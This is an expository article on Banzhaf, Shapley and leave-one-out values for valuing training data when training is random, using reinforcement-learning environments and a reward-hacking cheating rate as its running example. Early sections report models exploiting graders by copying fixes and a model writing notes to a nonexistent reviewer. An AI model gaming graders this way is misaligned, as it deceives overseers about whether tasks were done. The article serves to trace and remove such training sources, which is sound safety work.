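# Banzhaf Values and Other Semivalues for Valuing Training Data When Training Is Random

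## How training data is valued, and where randomness enters

Data valuation scores each piece of a machine-learning model's training data by how much it changes the trained model. Engineers use the scores to find mislabeled or harmful examples, choose which data to keep, and decide how much to pay data suppliers. The best-known scores come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how to credit members of a group for a result they produced together. Because training a neural network involves chance, repeating the calculation on the same data gives different scores. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) showed how much the scores can vary and argued that one of them, the Banzhaf value, is less affected by this randomness than the more popular Shapley value.

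### Players, utility and marginal contribution

The units that receive scores are called players. In most of the literature, a player is one training example, such as a labeled photograph, but the definitions do not fix the size of the unit. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) treats whole datasets as players. *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (2025) uses trajectories, which are the recorded runs a controller learns from.

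Write N for the full set of n players and S for any subset of it. The utility U(S) is the measured score of a model trained only on the players in S. For an image classifier this is usually accuracy on held-out images. It can equally be the share of test tasks on which a model cheats, in which case a high utility is bad news and a high value marks a culprit. The marginal contribution of player i to a subset S that lacks i is the change in utility when i joins:

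U(S ∪ i) − U(S)

A player has one marginal contribution for each subset of the other players, and these contributions can differ widely. For example, a photograph of a cat adds a lot to a training set without cats but almost nothing to one with ten thousand. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n players, and each new subset requires a training run, as Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*

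### Reinforcement-learning environments as players

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt (a rollout), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring strategies more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organization Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine their effects. A task adds a prompt and a grader to the environment. One common environment is a copy of a software repository with a failing test suite, where the model can read files and run code. The prompt is a request to fix the code, and the grader runs the tests.

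Graders have flaws that a model can exploit. In the repository example, the model may find a later version of the code that already contains the repair and copy it. The tests pass, so training reinforces the copying. This is called reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to it first among the qualities of a good environment.

A habit learned in one environment can also turn up in others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model in February 2026. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit carried over from environments whose prompts did mention one. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in its production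 mix for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Anthropic believes that environments that reward cheating, or that a model can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. A developer who finds a bad habit in a finished model therefore has good reason to look for the environment that caused it, so as to repair or remove that environment.

Environments fit the role of players fairly well, because specialized companies build and sell them as separate products, and a developer can leave one out of the mix without altering the rest. But an environment can hold one task or hundreds, and Barber and Denain call the boundary between environment and task "somewhat fuzzy". Whoever computes the values first has to decide whether a player is one task, one simulated website or a whole family of similar products.

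### Three values, worked by hand

Suppose a developer has three environments, A, B and C, and knows the cheating rate that results from training on each subset. The empty subset stands for the model before any reinforcement learning.

| Subset | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |

The leave-one-out value is the drop in utility when one player leaves the full set, U(N) − U(N without i). Without A the cheating rate falls from 0.40 to 0, so A scores 0.40. Similarly, B scores 0.30 and C scores 0.10. The scores add up to 0.80, twice the actual cheating rate, because most of the cheating needs both A and B, and each gets full credit for it. Leave-one-out gives too little credit when environments are redundant. If two environments taught the same exploit equally well, removing either one would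 change nothing, so both would score zero.

The Shapley value takes the other subsets into account. Imagine adding the players one at a time in random order and recording how much the utility changes when A arrives. A comes first in a third of all orders and adds 0.10. It comes last in another third and adds 0.40. In a sixth of the orders it follows B alone and adds 0.30, and in the remaining sixth it follows C alone and adds 0.10. The average is

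0.10/3 + 0.30/6 + 0.10/6 + 0.40/3 = 0.233

A's Banzhaf value is the unweighted average of its marginal contributions to all four subsets of the other players, (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.40)/4 = 0.225.

| Player | Added to nothing | Added to one other | Added to both others | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 (B), 0.10 (C) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.233 | 0.225 |
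| B | 0 | 0.20 (A), 0 (C) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| C | 0 | 0 (A), 0 (B) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Sum | | | | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.375 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are nearly the same with three players, but they differ more as the number of players grows. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, and most subsets contain about half the players. With 21 environments, each is valued by adding it to subsets of the other 20. Subsets of 8 to 12 environments get about 74% of the weight in the Banzhaf value and 24% in the Shapley value. The subset of all 20, which is the only one leave-one-out uses, gets about 5% of the Shapley weight and less than a millionth of the Banzhaf weight. A developer who trains on everything available may find the Banzhaf figure odd, since it means the Banzhaf value mostly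 describes mixes that the developer would never use.

The Banzhaf value began as a measure of voting power, the chance that one member's vote decides the outcome when all the others vote at random. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount in *Voting Power Measurement* that the geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946 and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

### Semivalues, and the axiom they drop

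Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values are all weighted averages of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the subset. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981), in *Value theory without efficiency*, characterized the whole class and called its members semivalues. In the notation used here, a semivalue has the form

φ(i) = Σ p(s) · [U(S ∪ i) − U(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that lack i, and s is the number of players in S. The weights p(s) are never negative, and over all those subsets they add up to one. Leave-one-out puts the entire weight on s = n − 1. The Banzhaf value has p(s) = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ throughout. The Shapley value divides a weight of 1/n evenly among the subsets of each size.

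The class of semivalues follows from a few axioms, conditions that a reasonable score should meet. Linearity means that if the utility is a weighted sum of two tests, the values are the same weighted sum of the values for each test. Under the dummy-player axiom, a player that changes the utility by the same amount c whichever subset it joins must have value c. Symmetry requires equal values for two players that are interchangeable in every subset. Dubey and colleagues add monotonicity, which means that a player that never lowers the utility cannot have a negative value. This condition rules out negative weights, and summaries of the theory in machine learning sometimes omit it.

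Dubey and colleagues also proved an equivalent description, in which the semivalue of player i is its expected marginal contribution to a random subset of the other players. To form the subset, one draws a number t between 0 and 1 from some probability distribution, then includes each of the other players independently with probability t. Each distribution yields exactly one semivalue. A uniform distribution gives the Shapley value, fixing t at 0.5 gives the Banzhaf value, and fixing it at 1 gives leave-one-out. Fixing t at any other number w gives a weighted Banzhaf value. Li and Yu study this family in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*. They also observe that the description presupposes one more axiom, consistency, which requires that adding a player that contributes nothing leave everyone else's value unchanged. Some authors, including Wang and Jia, use "semivalue" more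 loosely and do not impose this axiom.

Semivalues need not satisfy efficiency, the requirement that the values sum to the total, U(N). (This assumes that the empty subset has utility zero; otherwise the total is the difference between U(N) and the utility of the untrained model.) The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency, as the sums in the table illustrate. Wang and Jia, following earlier work by Kwon and Zou, consider the loss of this property minor. Test accuracy is rarely money, so it doesn't need to be divided exactly, and tasks such as finding bad data use only the ranking of the values, which stays the same when they are all multiplied by a positive constant.

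That seems right for ranking and less right for apportioning blame. With Shapley values, we can say that A accounts for 0.233 of a cheating rate of 0.40, or 58% of it. We can't say this directly with Banzhaf values, because they need not add up to the total, and rescaling them so that they do is risky. Felsenthal and Machover insist that influence is not a share of a fixed prize. In their example, a change of voting rule raises a voter's Banzhaf power from 1/4 to 3/8 but lowers the voter's share of the combined power from 1/3 to 1/4.

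### Why a utility is a random quantity

In practice, U(S) varies between training runs, because two runs on the same players produce different models with different scores. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) adopts a distinction between algorithmic and implementation-level causes. The algorithmic causes are deliberate: the network's random starting weights (its initialization), the random order of the examples, random alterations of the data, and techniques such as dropout that switch off parts of the network at random. The implementation-level causes lie in hardware and low-level software. For example, parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors.

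A random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, controls the algorithmic causes, but measurements suggest that fixing only the worst of them would leave much of the variation in place. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the spread in final loss (prediction error) for a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialization did and 0.0072 when only data order did. Each figure rests on just five models, so the differences among them mean little, but either source alone clearly produced most of the spread. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found the same pattern in an image generator, where initialization alone reproduced 67% of the full standard deviation in image quality, data order alone 51% and the random noise in the training objective alone 77%. The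 variances from these three sources sum to about 1.3 times the total, whereas they would sum to the total if the sources acted independently and their effects added up. Apparently, a small disturbance from any source is enough to change the course of training.

The effect of randomness also depends on the choice of score. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), initialization and data order had no effect on accuracy for test data like the training data, but they changed how the models behaved on unfamiliar inputs. A cheating rate on new tasks is more like a measure of behavior on unfamiliar inputs, so it may vary between training runs even when accuracy is stable.

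Reinforcement learning adds further sources of randomness. The model samples its rollouts, so the training data are themselves random, and each update changes the model that produces the next batch. Exploration, in which the model tries actions with unknown rewards, can then turn a small chance difference into a large one. Suppose each rollout has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a certain exploit, and the model generates a thousand rollouts before it settles on an honest method. About 63% of runs will produce the exploit at least once and may learn it, while the rest will never produce it. The average cheating rate across such runs can be far from the rate in any single run. The size of the differences between seeds in real reinforcement-learning runs has to be measured.

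### Expected utility and the price of averaging

"Utility" can now mean either the expected utility, which is the average score over all the runs that could result from training on S, or a single noisy measurement, which is the score of one trained model. Wang and Jia propose to define U(S) as the expected utility, which makes the values fixed properties of the data and the training method. Because semivalues are linear in the utility, a semivalue computed from noisy measurements is correct on average as long as the measurements are. However, the noise makes the computed values vary, and this variation can hide the differences between the true values. Wang and Jia computed values for 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in five repetitions that differed only in the training seed. They compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical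 rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value. Five of the images had wrong labels, and their values overlapped heavily with those of the clean ones. Single images are a hard case because one photograph barely affects a trained network, but an environment may well have a larger effect.

Training several models on each subset and averaging their scores reduces the noise, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. In the example with three environments, suppose that cheating rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10. C's true leave-one-out value is 0.10. With one run on ABC and one on AB, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and if the noise is normally distributed, C appears to reduce cheating in roughly one attempt out of four. Reducing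 that standard deviation to 0.03 takes 23 runs per subset, or 184 for all eight subsets. Twenty environments have over a million subsets, so even one run per subset would take over a million runs.

Researchers do carry out this much retraining on small problems. *RL-IF* (2026), a study of how training data influence reinforcement learning, notes that removing a single sample gives an extremely low signal-to-noise ratio. To check its method, the study instead removed 100 different groups of 4,096 samples each and retrained 32 times for each group. These 3,200 runs per benchmark were feasible because the benchmarks were simulated walking robots and the training lasted two rounds.

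At the scale of a commercial language model, a comparison may have to rest on one run per side. Anthropic described such a case in September 2026. The company had trained two versions of its Claude Mythos 5 model, one with a few environments designed to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the run-to-run variance the company had seen before. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. After further experiments, the company became reasonably confident that leaving the environments out had been a mistake. The comparison amounted to a leave-one-out measurement with a small group of environments as the player, but it was confounded because the released version also had different rewards for asking clarifying questions. Even without that confound, the company would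 have had only one difference between two noisy scores.

Averaging reduces the noise in each utility. Wang and Jia instead focused on the weights and looked for the semivalue whose ranking stays unchanged under the most noise.

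## The theorem that the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise

To compare semivalues, Wang and Jia ask how much the utilities must change before two players trade places in the ranking. They put the utilities of all 2ⁿ subsets in a single vector U, which noise changes to Û. The size of the disturbance is the Euclidean length of Û − U, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the three environments in the previous section, U has eight entries. If noise changes two of them by 0.05 each, the disturbance has length √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071.

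### The gap between two players

The order of players i and j depends only on the gap φ(i) − φ(j). Subtracting one value from the other cancels the utility of every subset that contains both players or neither, which leaves

φ(i) − φ(j) = Σ q(s) · [U(S ∪ i) − U(S ∪ j)], where q(s) = p(s) + p(s + 1)

The sum runs over all subsets S that contain neither i nor j. Each bracketed term is a swap effect, the change in utility when i replaces j. The weights q(s) add up to one over these subsets, so the gap is a weighted average of swap effects.

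In the table of cheating rates, replacing B with A raises the rate from 0 to 0.10, whether or not C is present. For all three values, the difference between A's and B's scores is a weighted average of these two increases, so A scored exactly 0.10 more than B.

If two players are almost equally useful, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order under any semivalue. Wang and Jia therefore consider only pairs that differ clearly under the true utilities. They call a pair τ-distinguishable if the average swap effect is at least τ at every subset size from 0 to n − 2. A and B are 0.10-distinguishable. B and C are not τ-distinguishable for any positive τ because neither causes cheating alone, even though B causes 0.20 more cheating than C once A is present.

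### The safety margin

The safety margin of a semivalue is the length of the shortest disturbance that can tie or reverse a τ-distinguishable pair of players, across all such pairs and all true utility vectors. Any shorter disturbance preserves the order of every such pair, whichever utilities it changes.

The margin can be found geometrically. The vectors for which i and j tie form a flat surface in a space of 2ⁿ dimensions. The distance from U to that surface is the gap divided by the length of the coefficient vector, whose entries multiply the utilities in the formula above. For a τ-distinguishable pair, the smallest possible gap is τ under every semivalue, because the weights always add up to one. The margin therefore depends only on the length of the coefficient vector, and a shorter vector gives a larger margin. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest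 sum of squares when they are all equal. The semivalue with the largest margin is therefore one with equal q(s), as the Banzhaf value has.

An adversary who wants to reverse the ranking of i and j with as little noise as possible would change the utilities with the largest weights. Leave-one-out compares i and j using only two subsets, the full set without i and the full set without j, so the adversary only needs to add noise to those two. Against the Banzhaf value, the adversary can do no better than spread the noise over all the subsets that contain exactly one of i and j, which is half of all subsets.

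Wang and Jia obtain these margins:

| Value | Safety margin | 10 players | 20 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | τ | τ | τ |
| Shapley | τ(n − 1) / √(Σ 1/C(n − 2, k − 1)) | 5.8τ | 13τ |
| Banzhaf | τ · 2^(n/2 − 1) | 16τ | 512τ |

In the Shapley formula, k runs from 1 to n − 1, and C(n − 2, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 players out of n − 2. The sum approaches 2 as n grows, so the Shapley margin increases roughly in proportion to the number of players. The Banzhaf margin grows faster, doubling with every two players added.

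These margins are all too large by a factor of √2. Each swap effect involves two utilities, U(S ∪ i) and U(S ∪ j), but the proof's formula for the length of the coefficient vector includes only one. In the example, leave-one-out ranks A above B because the cheating rate is 0.10 on AC and 0 on BC. Changing both rates to 0.05 produces a tie, and that disturbance has length 0.071, less than the formula's margin of 0.10. The same factor applies to every semivalue, so the Banzhaf value still has the largest margin and the ratios in the table are correct.

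Some other semivalues tie with the Banzhaf value for the largest margin. As Wang and Jia point out, q(s) is also constant if p(s) alternates between one number for even subset sizes and another for odd sizes. They set these semivalues aside because there is no natural reason to weight odd and even sizes differently. With three players, the Shapley value is one of them, since its weights p(s) are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. With four or more players, the consistency axiom that Li and Yu include in their definition of a semivalue excludes all of these other semivalues.

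Wang and Jia also use the margins to explain why Shapley values often do better than leave-one-out at selecting data when training is random. This can't be the whole explanation, because Shapley values also do better when training is deterministic. Wang and Jia acknowledge this and call the reason an open question.

### How far noise can move the values themselves

A companion theorem concerns the sizes of the values instead of their order. The Lipschitz constant L of a semivalue is the smallest number for which

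‖φ(U) − φ(Û)‖ ≤ L · ‖U − Û‖

holds for every pair of utility vectors, where the bars denote Euclidean length and φ(U) is the list of all n values. A small L means that noise in the utilities can't move the values far. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the smallest constant of any semivalue, L = 1/2^(n/2 − 1).

A semivalue multiplies U by a fixed matrix with one row per player and one column per subset, and L is the most that this matrix can stretch a vector. The symmetry between players gives L² = d₁ + (n − 1)d₂, with

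d₁ = 2 Σ C(n − 1, s) · p(s)²

d₂ = Σ C(n − 2, s) · [p(s + 1) − p(s)]²

Here d₁ is the squared length of a row and d₂ is the inner product of two different rows. Because the weights of a semivalue add up to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1 = [Σ C(n − 1, s) · p(s)]² ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ · Σ C(n − 1, s) · p(s)²

It follows that d₁ is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻², and d₂ is at least zero because it is a sum of squares. Only equal weights reach both minimums, so here the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that tolerates the most noise.

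*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) lists the constants for all three values. It studies scores for a model's input features, but the mathematics is the same. The constant is √(n + 1) for leave-one-out and √(2/n) for the Shapley value. With 20 players, the constants are 4.6 for leave-one-out, 0.32 for Shapley and 0.002 for Banzhaf.

These figures are harder to interpret than the safety margins. The leave-one-out constant is large partly because an error in U(N) shifts all n values together, which leaves their order unchanged. Wang and Jia also point out that semivalues without the efficiency axiom come on different scales. Suppose 20 environments cause cheating only when all 20 are present, and the cheating rate is then 100%. Each environment has a Shapley value of 0.05 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.000002. The Lipschitz constant of the Banzhaf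 value is 162 times smaller than that of the Shapley value, but the value itself is 26,000 times smaller. Wang and Jia therefore base their main argument on rankings.

### What the exponential margin means for a training run

A margin of 512τ provides less tolerance than it seems to, because the length of the noise also grows with the number of players. Suppose a developer trains once on each of the 2ⁿ subsets, and the errors are independent with standard deviation σ. The squared length of the noise is the sum of 2ⁿ squared errors that average σ² each, so the noise typically has length σ · 2^(n/2). Wang and Jia note this rate of growth when they analyze their estimator.

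The Banzhaf margin of τ · 2^(n/2 − 1) exceeds this length only if σ is below τ/2, however many players there are. With the corrected constant, the limit is about 0.35τ. If two environments differ by 0.05 in their effect on the cheating rate, the guarantee holds only if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 0.018. The limits for the other two values become stricter as players are added. With 20 players and the published constants, σ must be below about τ/80 for the Shapley value and τ/1024 for leave-one-out. The exponential factor therefore describes how quickly the worst-case guarantees for the other values weaken.

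The guarantee is also very pessimistic about ordinary training noise, because independent errors mostly cancel. With 20 players and independent errors of standard deviation σ, the Banzhaf gap between two players has a standard deviation of σ/362. If σ is 0.10 and the true gap is 0.05, the noise is far larger than the guarantee covers, but the gap's standard deviation is only 0.0003, so the pair is practically certain to be ranked correctly.

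The difference between the worst and average cases is just as large for the Shapley value. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich, 2020) proves a bound for each case. If an adversary chooses the direction of the noise, the squared error in the Shapley values can reach 2/n times the squared length of the noise. If all directions are equally likely, the expected squared error is at most 6/(n2ⁿ) times the squared length. For 20 players, the average-case bound is about 350,000 times smaller.

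The cancellation depends on averaging over a million training runs. Leave-one-out needs only 20 subsets to rank 20 players, so in the comparison above it uses only 20 of those runs. If the developer instead divided the same million runs equally among the 20 subsets, each would get about 52,000, and the standard deviation of a leave-one-out gap would fall to σ/162. The advantage of the Banzhaf value would then shrink from a factor of 512 to about 2.2, which is a fairer measure of its noise tolerance per training run when errors are independent and equally large.

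Wang and Jia tested the theorem on ten synthetic data points, few enough to compute the utilities of all 1,024 subsets. They added independent Gaussian noise of equal variance to these utilities and repeated this 20 times at each noise level. The Banzhaf ranking was the most stable, as the theorem predicts. But they computed every value from the same full table of noisy utilities, even though leave-one-out uses only 11 of them. Neither the test nor the theorem shows which value is most stable for a given number of training runs, because both assume that all 2ⁿ utilities are available.

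### Why Wang and Jia chose a worst-case definition

A margin based on the actual distribution of training noise would be more informative, but Wang and Jia did not use one because even very simple training produces noise that is hard to describe. Their example is a linear regression with one parameter, a random Gaussian starting value and updates that use all the data at once. The parameter stays Gaussian throughout training, but the validation error follows a generalized chi-squared distribution, which has no convenient formula. If each update uses a random batch of the data instead, the parameter's own distribution becomes intractable after the first step. A complete description would also need the noise distribution for each of the 2ⁿ subsets.

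Their remaining reason is that the source of the noise may be unknown. Privacy rules may hide the data until after a value is chosen, and hardware faults, software bugs or attackers may alter the scores. Wang and Jia compare their definition with differential privacy, which protects individual records against any attack.

A crude model of random noise also favors the Banzhaf value, so the difficulty of describing noise exactly is a weaker reason to assume an adversary than it looks. If errors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the gap is σ times the length of the coefficient vector. That length also determines the safety margin, so the equal weights that are best against an adversary are also best for random noise, as long as the crude model is roughly right.

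The Banzhaf value's advantage against an adversary depends on how the adversary's changes are limited. A limit on their Euclidean length restricts the total amount of change, so an adversary who makes large changes to a few utilities does little damage to the Banzhaf value. The advantage disappears if the limit applies instead to the largest change in any single utility. Lin and colleagues find that the bound on the error in the values is then identical for leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values. The same is true of rankings, because the gap is a weighted average of swap effects. Changes smaller than τ/2 in each utility cannot reverse a τ-distinguishable pair under any semivalue, and changes of τ/2 can produce a tie under all of them.

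A large safety margin gives little protection against a developer who manipulates the ranking by choosing how to score the models, since that choice can change every utility at once. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) measures how far each data point's rank can move between alternative utility functions. The Banzhaf ranking was very stable when only the treatment of very small subsets changed, because the Banzhaf value gives those subsets little weight. But across the choices in the study, the rank of the median data point could shift substantially, and between 2% and 5% of points could move into or out of the bottom 10%, which a developer might discard.

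The main limit of the result, as Wang and Jia acknowledge, is that a guarantee against arbitrary or adversarial noise may be too conservative when the source of the noise is known. They call for definitions based on the noise that training produces.

### Equal noise and a difference at every size

Euclidean length counts a change of 0.05 in the utility of a two-player subset the same as a change of 0.05 in the utility of the full set. That is reasonable if training is about equally noisy on every subset. If small training sets give noisier scores than large ones, or the reverse, the best weights should favor the less noisy subsets. Li and Yu's noise model has one variance parameter for players in the subset and another for players outside it, and the Banzhaf value is the most robust semivalue only when the two are equal.

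The theorem also assumes that the better player is better by at least τ at every subset size. *BANGS* (2024), which uses Banzhaf values to choose which of a graph model's own predictions to train on, requires this difference only in subsets below a chosen size, but its value then leaves out all larger subsets. That would not help with a behavior that appears only when certain players are combined in a large training set.

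Without the assumption, leave-one-out can tolerate more noise than the Banzhaf value, as it does for environments B and C. These two differ only when A is present, where the cheating rate is 0.30 with B and 0.10 with C. Leave-one-out compares only these two rates, and the shortest disturbance that makes them equal has length 0.14. The Banzhaf value averages this difference of 0.20 with the difference of zero between B alone and C alone, and a disturbance of length 0.10 can make B and C tie.

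## Estimating the values from a limited number of training runs

A developer who cannot train on every subset has to train on a sample of them and estimate the values from the resulting scores. These estimates can be wrong because seed noise moves each score away from its expected utility and because the sampled subsets may not be typical of the rest. The size of both errors depends on the estimator, which is the procedure that picks the subsets and calculates values from their scores. A poor estimator can add far more noise than a poor choice of semivalue.

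### Sampling marginal contributions

The usual estimator for the Shapley value is permutation sampling, which follows the definition directly. It puts the players in a random order and trains on the first player, then the first two, and so on up to the full set. It repeats this with new orders and averages each player's marginal contributions. One order takes n training runs, since the untrained model supplies the utility of the empty subset, and yields one marginal contribution per player.

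Simple sampling estimates the Banzhaf value of one environment at a time. To value environment A, a developer flips a coin to decide whether to include each of the other environments, trains on the selected ones with and without A, and records the difference between the two results. The average difference over many repetitions estimates A's value, but these runs aren't used to estimate the value of any other environment. With 20 environments and 1,000 training runs, simple sampling produces only 25 marginal contributions per environment, compared with 50 for permutation sampling.

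### Maximum sample reuse

Wang and Jia introduced maximum sample reuse (MSR) to avoid this waste. Because the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, it is the difference between two plain averages:

φ(i) = (average utility of all subsets with i) − (average utility of all subsets without i)

MSR draws m random subsets, including each player with probability 1/2, and trains once on each subset. It estimates a player's value as the average score of the runs with that player minus the average score of the runs without it. Every run is used in the estimate for every player, and MSR doesn't require pairs of runs whose subsets differ by exactly one player.

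Suppose the sampled subsets in the cheating example are A, B, C and ABC, with rates of 0.10, 0, 0 and 0.40. The estimate for A is (0.10 + 0.40)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.25, close to the true value of 0.225. B and C both get (0 + 0.40)/2 − (0.10 + 0)/2 = 0.15, which is close to B's true value of 0.125 but six times C's true value of 0.025. This error comes entirely from the choice of subsets, not from seed noise.

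Wang and Jia prove bounds on the number of runs needed to keep the error of every value below ε with probability 1 − δ. The bound grows like (n/ε²) · log(n/δ) for simple sampling and like (1/ε²) · log(n/δ) for maximum sample reuse (MSR), so reusing samples reduces the bound by a factor of n. The constants are too pessimistic for planning. With 20 players and ε and δ both at 0.05, the explicit bound in the MSR proof requires about 97,000 runs.

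They also extend the MSR bound to noisy scores, with an extra error of γ/2^(n/2 − 1), where γ is the length of the noise vector. When γ is its typical size, σ · 2^(n/2), the extra error is 2σ, and more runs do not reduce it. This is another worst-case result, since independent noise averages out as the number of runs grows.

### The link to factorial experiments

Statisticians have long made the same calculation in two-level factorial experiments, where each factor is on or off in each run. A factor's main effect is the average result with the factor on minus the average result with it off. If the factors are players and the results are utilities, the main effects over all 2ⁿ combinations are the Banzhaf values. For example, the average cheating rate is 0.175 over the four subsets with B and 0.05 over the four without it, so B's Banzhaf value is 0.125.

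MSR therefore estimates the main effects of a factorial experiment from randomly chosen combinations. Experimenters usually choose the combinations deliberately, so that each factor is on in half the runs and each pair of factors is balanced. The subsets A, B, C and ABC are a balanced half of the eight possible combinations. The estimate for C is still wrong, because C is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent, so the joint effect of A and B looks like an effect of C. Statisticians call this aliasing, and they add runs when they suspect joint effects are large.

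### Regression

MSR also confuses the separate effects of players when the sample is unbalanced. If the runs with C happen to include A more often than the runs without C, part of A's effect ends up in C's estimate. Regression can correct for this by estimating all the players together. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, proposed the model

U(S) ≈ Σ φ(i) · x(i, S)

where x(i, S) is +½ if player i is in S and −½ if it is not. They prove that a least-squares fit to all 2ⁿ subsets returns exactly the Banzhaf values, whether or not the utility is really a sum of separate effects. The proof rests on balance. Any two players are together (both in or both out) in half of all subsets and apart in the other half, so their columns in the regression are uncorrelated.

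Kernel Banzhaf fits the same model to a sample. It draws random subsets and pairs each one with its complement, the players left out. Pairing puts every player in exactly half of the runs and cancels any constant in the utilities. If the effects are additive and the scores have no noise, the fit recovers the exact values once the sample contains n linearly independent rows. The method needs more runs as the utility becomes less additive.

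Liu and colleagues tested the estimators on eight datasets. Their players were the input features of a decision-tree model, for which exact Banzhaf values are quick to compute. On a credit-scoring dataset with 20 features and 400 evaluations, the median relative squared error was 0.0009 for Kernel Banzhaf, 0.016 for simple sampling and 0.051 for MSR. MSR did worse than simple sampling on all eight datasets, although it had converged faster in Wang and Jia's test on ten synthetic points. Simple sampling compares two subsets that differ only by the player in question, so everything they have in common cancels. When the scores are exact, this cancellation can reduce error more than MSR's reuse of samples does.

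The ranking of the methods changed when Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every score. Simple sampling became the least accurate at every noise level, because each of its differences contains two noisy scores and few differences are available per player. Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate at low noise levels, and MSR matched it at high ones, as one would expect if regression removes the error due to unbalanced subsets but cannot remove seed noise. Regression was never clearly worse than MSR in these tests, so it is the safer choice for a developer with noisy training runs.

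### Reusing runs for every semivalue

Wang and Jia argued that efficient reuse is a unique advantage of the Banzhaf value. Estimating Shapley values from MSR's random subsets would require reweighting the scores, some by enormous factors. With 24 players, the score of a one-player subset would need a weight of about 350,000. Wang and Jia also proved that no way of drawing subsets makes the Shapley value equal to a difference between two plain averages. The proof does not apply to semivalues whose weights p(s) form a geometric series. These are the weighted Banzhaf values, and MSR works for them if the coin is biased.

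Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, avoided both obstacles by sorting the runs by subset size. Write M(s) for the total weight that a semivalue gives to subsets of size s, which is 1/n at every size for the Shapley value. Then

φ(i) = Σ M(s) · [average utility with i at size s + 1 − average utility without i at size s]

where s runs from 0 to n − 1. The algorithm draws a subset size from a chosen distribution, draws a random subset of that size and trains on it. For every player in the subset, it adds the score to that player's running average for "present at this size", and for every other player to the average for "absent at this size". Every run updates every player, as in MSR, and no weight exceeds 1. (The algorithm evaluates all subsets of sizes 0, 1, n − 1 and n separately, which takes 2n + 2 runs.) At the end, the developer can combine the stored averages into any semivalue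 without further training.

The distribution of subset sizes still matters. For the Shapley value, the best probability of drawing a subset of size s is proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), which favors small and large subsets. With 20 players, sizes 2 and 18 each come up about 1.7 times as often as size 10. Li and Yu show that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to n log n, the same rate as for MSR when measuring total error across all players. The best previous guarantee for the Shapley value had an extra factor of log n.

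They checked the method on small image classifiers with 24 training examples, few enough to compute exact values from all the subsets. It was the fastest estimator for the Shapley value on every utility they tried. They fixed the training seed, so these results concern only sampling error.

The 2023 claim of uniqueness therefore holds only for estimators that subtract one unweighted average from another. Shapley value estimators can also reuse samples, and a fair comparison of noise tolerance should use estimators that do.

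### How much seed noise reaches each value

Wang and Jia chose not to define a safety margin for sampled estimates, because it would depend on the estimator as well as the semivalue. But the effect of independent noise is easy to calculate for each combination of estimator and semivalue. Suppose a developer can do m training runs, and seed noise gives each score an independent error with variance σ².

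MSR estimates a value as the difference between two averages of about m/2 scores each. Each average has a noise variance of 2σ²/m, so the estimate has a noise variance of 4σ²/m, regardless of the number of players.

With m training runs and n players, permutation sampling completes m/n orders. Each marginal contribution is the difference between two scores, each with noise variance σ², so its noise variance is 2σ². A player's estimated value is the average of m/n marginal contributions, so its noise variance is 2nσ²/m.

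For the Shapley value with chosen subset sizes, let T(s) be the number of runs of size s. A fraction s/n of them include player i, so the average with i has a noise variance of nσ²/(s · T(s)), and the average without i has nσ²/((n − s) · T(s)). Both enter the value with weight 1/n, and together they contribute σ²/(s(n − s) · T(s)). The empty and full sets contribute σ²/(n² · T(s)) each. Dividing the m runs among the sizes so as to minimize the sum gives

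(Σ 1/√(s(n − s)) + 2/n)² · σ²/m

where s runs from 1 to n − 1. As n grows, the expression in parentheses approaches π, so the variance approaches π²σ²/m.

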